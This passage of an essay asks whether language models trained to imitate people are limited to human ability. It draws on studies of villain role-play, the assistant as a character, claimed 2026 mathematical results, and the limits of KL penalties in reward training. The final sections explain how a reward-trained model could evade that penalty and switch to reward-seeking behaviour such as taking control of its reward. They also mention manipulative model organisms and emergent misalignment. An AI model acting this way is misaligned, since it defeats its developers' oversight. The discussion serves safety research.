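Jun and colleagues tested five models on 211 characters and found that all five played immoral characters less well than moral ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 44.8 in moral scenes and 35.6 in immoral ones, averaged over three criteria. Human raters also gave immoral characters lower marks. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

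They then had a language model rewrite moral characters as immoral ones, keeping the length and style of the profiles. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.1 to 15.9. It scored 29.7 with characters who were immoral from the start, so the rewriting itself probably lowered the score somewhat. But rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised the score to 33.1, which a harmful effect of rewriting can't explain.

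Jun and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to preference training. Some of it existed before that training, and they note that conflict, manipulation and harm may be harder to write.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, included a base model in a similar comparison. They had four versions of OLMo continue short stories from *The New Yorker* and used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence. About 20% of sentences in the human endings expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the fully trained one. Post-training therefore reduced conflict from above the human level to well below it.

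Most of these stories presumably didn't call for a villain, whereas Yi and colleagues' profiles demanded cruelty and ambition, and open hostility is the simplest way to meet that demand. This may explain why the villains shout too much while the trained model's stories contain little conflict. A count of conflict doesn't measure how well the model portrays it. The base model's 47% was also further from the human figure than the trained model's 7.5%.

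### A limit that other training could remove

Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. An example shows what this would do. Suppose a base model has Maeve scheme in 60% of its versions of the scene and shout in the other 40%. In its idealised form, preference training multiplies the probability of each version by a factor that depends on how much raters like it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the factor for scheming is a quarter of the factor for shouting, the share of versions in which she schemes becomes

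(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4) = 27%

If a program always picks the likelier version, the villain schemes every time before this training and shouts every time after it. The model can still write the scheming version, and removing the factor would return that version's probability to 60%. If the base model had been unable to write it, the probability would have been zero, and multiplying by any factor would have left it at zero.

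Jun and colleagues found evidence that real models keep some of this suppressed ability. They changed how the program chose words, without retraining the network, and raised fidelity in immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral-Small. Moral scenes stayed about as good or improved. Even after the change, a separate safety model flagged fewer than 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines as unsafe, so most of what had been suppressed was harmless fiction.

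Further training can also shift these habits. Lai and colleagues trained two small models on examples of role-consistent decisions, and both then took the role's side more often in all eight role categories. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt had only a small and unstable effect.

A model can be the effective author of a character and still write a weaker one than the human author did. A novelist wrote Maeve as a seducer. Claude Opus 4.1 decided what its own Maeve said, and she may well have been limited by a habit of the model's rather than by its ability. A model's limits aren't necessarily higher than the human author's, because they include its habits as well as its knowledge and reasoning.

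A badly played villain is also weak evidence for the human-level ceiling claim, because a model that imitated novelists faithfully would have kept Maeve's temper under control. Preference training moved these models away from what human authors write, and it could affect a brilliant detective in the same way. If a model solved a mystery as a plain puzzle but its detective didn't, the cause might be a habit from training, such as explaining everything too early.

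Developers may hesitate to remove the limit if better villains require a worse assistant. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that a small amount of further training can give leading models narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative personas, but this is different from a helpful model being able to play such people. Sturgeon and colleagues measured a similar difference when they compared training on a historical character with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment moved the model's internal representation of false statements about historical atrocities 28% of the way towards its average for true statements, compared with 5% for beliefs of the period after training on a historical character. This suggests that a model can learn to play a part without much change to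 what it represents as true, although they tested this with historical figures and not with villains.

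## The chatbot assistant as a character written by people

Post-training makes the model worse at playing many villains because it trains it to play a helpful and honest assistant. The assistant is also a character written by people. Unlike a detective in a story, it does real work, so we can compare its output with what its authors could have worked out themselves.

### Fourteen sample conversations

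Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made an assistant out of a base model without retraining it. In front of every request they put 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in total, in which an AI helps a person. Two of the researchers wrote these ad hoc, before the team had built any tests. The user's request appeared as the human's next line, and the model continued the document by writing the AI's reply. The model ended the reply by writing the label that introduces the human's next line, as in a play script.

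In none of the 14 conversations did the AI refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation, but the models often avoided harmful behavior. The averaging formula suggests that they could infer this behavior from the AI's manners, since someone who writes 14 conversations with a polite, careful AI would probably also have it decline to help build a bomb. The two researchers therefore determined more about the character than they wrote down, because the model filled in what their examples implied.

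Small models did worse on language and coding tests when the conversations were in the prompt, presumably because the extra text interfered. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well with the conversations as without, so playing the assistant reduced their ability almost not at all. This fits the view that the model's ability sets the character's limit. It doesn't rule out the view that the human author sets it, because these models had learned to program by imitating human programmers, and nobody suggested that the models had surpassed those programmers.

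Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training text, which would limit it to the performance shown there. Their example was honesty. An assistant that imitates honest-sounding people may imply that it can book a flight, because those people can. Human writing doesn't contain the right answer, which depends on what this particular model can do.

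Askell and colleagues also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to rank answers by quality. Ranking worked much better than imitation when answers came in many grades of quality, as summaries do, but little better when they simply passed or failed, as code does on its tests. A model that can rank answers can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which they expected to outperform imitation on some problems. Developers later trained ChatGPT and its successors with rewards of this kind.

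### The model as author and the assistant as character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the assistant largely remains a character even after extensive training. The paper, written for Anthropic, builds on the simulator idea of Janus and others. It proposes that post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can play and refines it into what the paper calls the Assistant. In this account, the model resembles an author, and a user who talks to a chatbot is mostly talking to the author's character.

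Some of their evidence comes from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a character resembles the assistant. The pattern already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. In another study, fewer than 1% of the internal features researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model.

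The assistant's slips also suggest that the model borrows from human characters. Claude has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded the claim about the blazer, but a person delivering goods might well wear one, and the model seems to have written the assistant as that sort of person.

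Other results count against the strictest version of the account, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, the assistant's preferences affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as the user. They gave the model a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, then had it write the user's next words, which report how the coin landed. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

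To explain the assistant's mistakes, Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong. Or the author may have been unable to write the character any better, perhaps because the author believed it too. Or the author may have used the line for another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only this last explanation would suggest that the author had stopped trying to portray the character.

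If a person tells a model to play a pupil who subtracts badly, that person has set the pupil's limits. Marks and colleagues think the model's own limits are usually the cause when an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry". The model is simulating a competent helper but can't supply the right count. They conclude that the character's intentions are human-like while the execution is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities".

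This is close to the model's-level view, though Marks and colleagues use it to explain why an assistant sometimes does worse than a person. By the same reasoning, an assistant written by a very capable model could do better than any person. But this reasoning gives only an upper limit. To reach it, the model also has to write the assistant as someone who might succeed, and in most human-written text, helpful assistants don't settle famous conjectures.

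An episode from earlier in 2026 suggests that modest expectations need not limit what the character written by the model can achieve. Anthropic had a research version of Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Claude didn't resolve the hypothesis, but it found a related new result along the way. Anthropic reports that Claude was skeptical of its finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A sensible human character would also have been skeptical, because most people who think they have made progress on this problem are mistaken.

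The assistant's human authors have also become harder to identify. In 2021 two people wrote the sample conversations. Anthropic now has a constitution for Claude, and Marks and colleagues describe this document as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of what an AI assistant can be. The people who judge answers in post-training also shape the character. Earlier chatbots do too, because text by and about them enters the training data of later ones.

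### Results that no person had found

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. Anthropic had released the assistant for general use the month before. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model worked on the problem during the World Cup final and that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

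The companies got many of the later results from unreleased research models. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from one such model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

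Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work wasn't a search for one object that breaks a rule. The model produced no results for roughly nine in ten of the problems it was given, which suggests that its own ability was still a limit.

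The clearest record of a model working alone concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has *n* statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three of the statements, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to be true. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million when *n* is 20 and a billion when it is 30. Researchers had found faster methods, but in all of them the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this, and a great deal of computer science relied on it.

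Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The method also counts the combinations that satisfy the conditions. A research version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 in 14 million tokens of output, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result at about the same time.

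Human ideas played a larger part in some of the other results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI system solved the problem in September. The system proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question mathematicians had been unable to settle for about 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours. But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been working on the problem for almost a year with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and it did not answer when he asked again about training.

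No public evidence shows that the drafts were in the training data. If they were, the system might have taken the approach from two human authors and supplied only the rest. A result is evidence of what a model can work out only if the decisive idea wasn't already in the text it learned from.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, on November 20 and released it as about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that his own checks of all 175,187 files finished the next day without an error. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

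Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and Alpöge's months of expert guidance. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards the matching version of the real problem. Claude then moved far ahead of him, partly through areas of number theory in which he is not an expert. Alpöge could publish the proof before he had mastered it, whereas the novelist could report that a scientist had proved a conjecture but couldn't print the proof.

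The people who wrote the assistant's character could not have produced these results, and neither could the much larger group whose text the models learned from. Humans supplied most of the material. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, on subjects as far apart as tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A number theorist quoted by *Quanta Magazine* said the Riemann argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But people who knew these pieces separately had not found the algorithm or the proof. In the 3-SAT case, the model was in effect the author of the decisive step.

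It is less clear how much the assistant's character contributed to the results. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt described a brilliant mathematician, a helpful assistant or no one in particular. Telling most assistants to play an expert makes little difference to their accuracy, so the wording may not have mattered much.

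### Drawing out ability or adding it

These results almost certainly didn't come from imitation alone. The note on how Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm doesn't describe Claude's training, but by 2024 the leading language models were all base models further trained with reinforcement learning. If imitation alone had produced the results, they would refute the claim of a human-level ceiling.

The proofs of 2026 could still be indirect evidence about imitation. If the later training only draws out abilities that the base model already had, imitating human text had already given a network the means to go beyond every human author. If the training adds new abilities, the proofs provide very little evidence about imitation.

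Marks and colleagues report that the first view is common among some AI developers. They illustrate it with a base model that can write good code but often writes bad code, because bad code is the more likely continuation. Later training may mostly change which of the two it writes. Two results fit this view. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and the chess model Maia-2 played far better as a weak player after Jiao and colleagues retrained only its last layer.

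Marks and colleagues cite one study that fits the view that later training adds little, and one that doesn't. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training data. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pre-trained models on difficult chess puzzles, the models appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

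The two findings are compatible. A failure to learn one kind of skill with a given amount of training doesn't show that more training would fail too. A small model also has less ability to draw out, so the chess result may not carry over to a large one. Reinforcement learning can create ability where there was none. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random numbers and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. They write that it is "very poorly understood" how much ability reinforcement learning creates in a language model that has already learned from most of what people have written, but they expect later training to add more ability as developers scale it up.

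In mathematics, whether training draws out an ability or adds one may also depend on how large a piece of work one looks at. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model finds a good next step 90% of the time. It completes the proof with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. If reinforcement learning raises the rate at each step to 99.5%, that probability becomes 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

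The base model could already take every step of the proof, so training only drew out those individual steps. But training did add the ability to produce the whole proof, which the base model lacked for any practical purpose. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 each. Even at $100 an attempt, 1.4 billion attempts would cost $140 billion.

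Some steps in a real proof are much harder than others, and the base model might never write the decisive one. Researchers could test this by giving the base model a finished proof up to the key idea and sampling many continuations. If the idea appeared once in a thousand tries, reinforcement learning probably made it more frequent. The case for a new ability would be much stronger if the idea never appeared in a million tries. The 3-SAT algorithm would suit this test because no human took part in finding it, but researchers would need access to the base model behind that version of Claude.

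A proof checker is another way to exceed the limits set by human authors, with or without reinforcement learning. It can pick out a correct proof that appears only once among a model's attempts, whereas a vote among the model's answers selects the right one only if it is the most common. If a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof, a million attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one. Each attempt would still imitate human writing, but the system as a whole would not, because it keeps only the attempts that pass the check.

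### A penalty for straying from an imitator

Developers know that rewards can teach a model unwanted behavior, so they usually keep it close to the base model during training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concludes that this doesn't keep the model's behavior within what people would do. Two of its four authors, Cohen and Hutter, defend the safety of imitation.

The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward. If the trained model takes an action *a* with probability π(*a*), and the base model with probability β(*a*), the penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*:

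Σₐ π(*a*) × log₂(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

The penalty is zero when the trained model and the base model behave identically. It is large when the trained model often does something the base model almost never would, and infinite if the base model gives that action a probability of exactly zero. If the base model copied a trustworthy person perfectly, limiting the penalty would protect against anything the person would never do.

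A base model only approximates the person it imitates, though. Suppose an office worker would never delete the company's backups, but an imitator trained on a limited amount of her work gives the deletion a probability of one in 1,000. If reward training raises that probability to one in two, the penalty for diverging from the imitator is only about 4 bits. The divergence from the worker herself would be infinite. The penalty therefore keeps the trained model close to the imitator's uncertain estimate of her behavior, not necessarily to her actual behavior.

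Cohen and his co-authors show that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator with a lot of data. Their imitator considers every computer program that might be generating the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight, with each additional bit of length halving the weight. For every program that has predicted the person correctly so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever brings the most reward.

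Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the person can distinguish them. If the extra instruction takes 30 bits to write, the longer program has about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator assigns the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about one in a billion. A reward-trained model can switch to that behavior completely for a penalty of about 30 bits.

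The model needs the bits for the switch only once, however long it goes on acting. Claude wrote 14 million tokens while finding the 3-SAT algorithm. A limit averaging a thousandth of a bit per token would allow 14,000 bits over a run of that length, hundreds of times more than the switch requires.

More data makes new events rarer, and the simplest ones left take longer to describe, but Cohen and his co-authors prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from enormous training sets. They propose using a different base, the imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

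The proof relies on an ideal imitator that no one can build, and on the worry that earning nearly the maximum reward would require dangerous behavior, such as taking control of the reward itself. Cohen and his co-authors also ran an experiment on Mixtral, a base model close to the best available at the time. They trained it with reinforcement learning and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it.

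The same weakness in the penalty also allows useful behavior that no person has shown. In the 200-step proof example, raising the rate of good steps from 90% to 99.5% adds about 24 bits to the total penalty, and the model goes from almost never finishing to finishing more than a third of the time. It stays fairly close to an imitator of people at every step, yet reaches a proof that people didn't find. A low penalty doesn't mean the network can find those steps, so the model's own ability remains a limit.

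Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation was not meant to cover a model trained by reward, so Claude's 3-SAT algorithm is not a counterexample to it. A company that trains its assistant by reward also cannot cite the defence to argue that the assistant is safe. The argument applies much better to the assistant of 2021, which was a base model with 14 conversations in its prompt.
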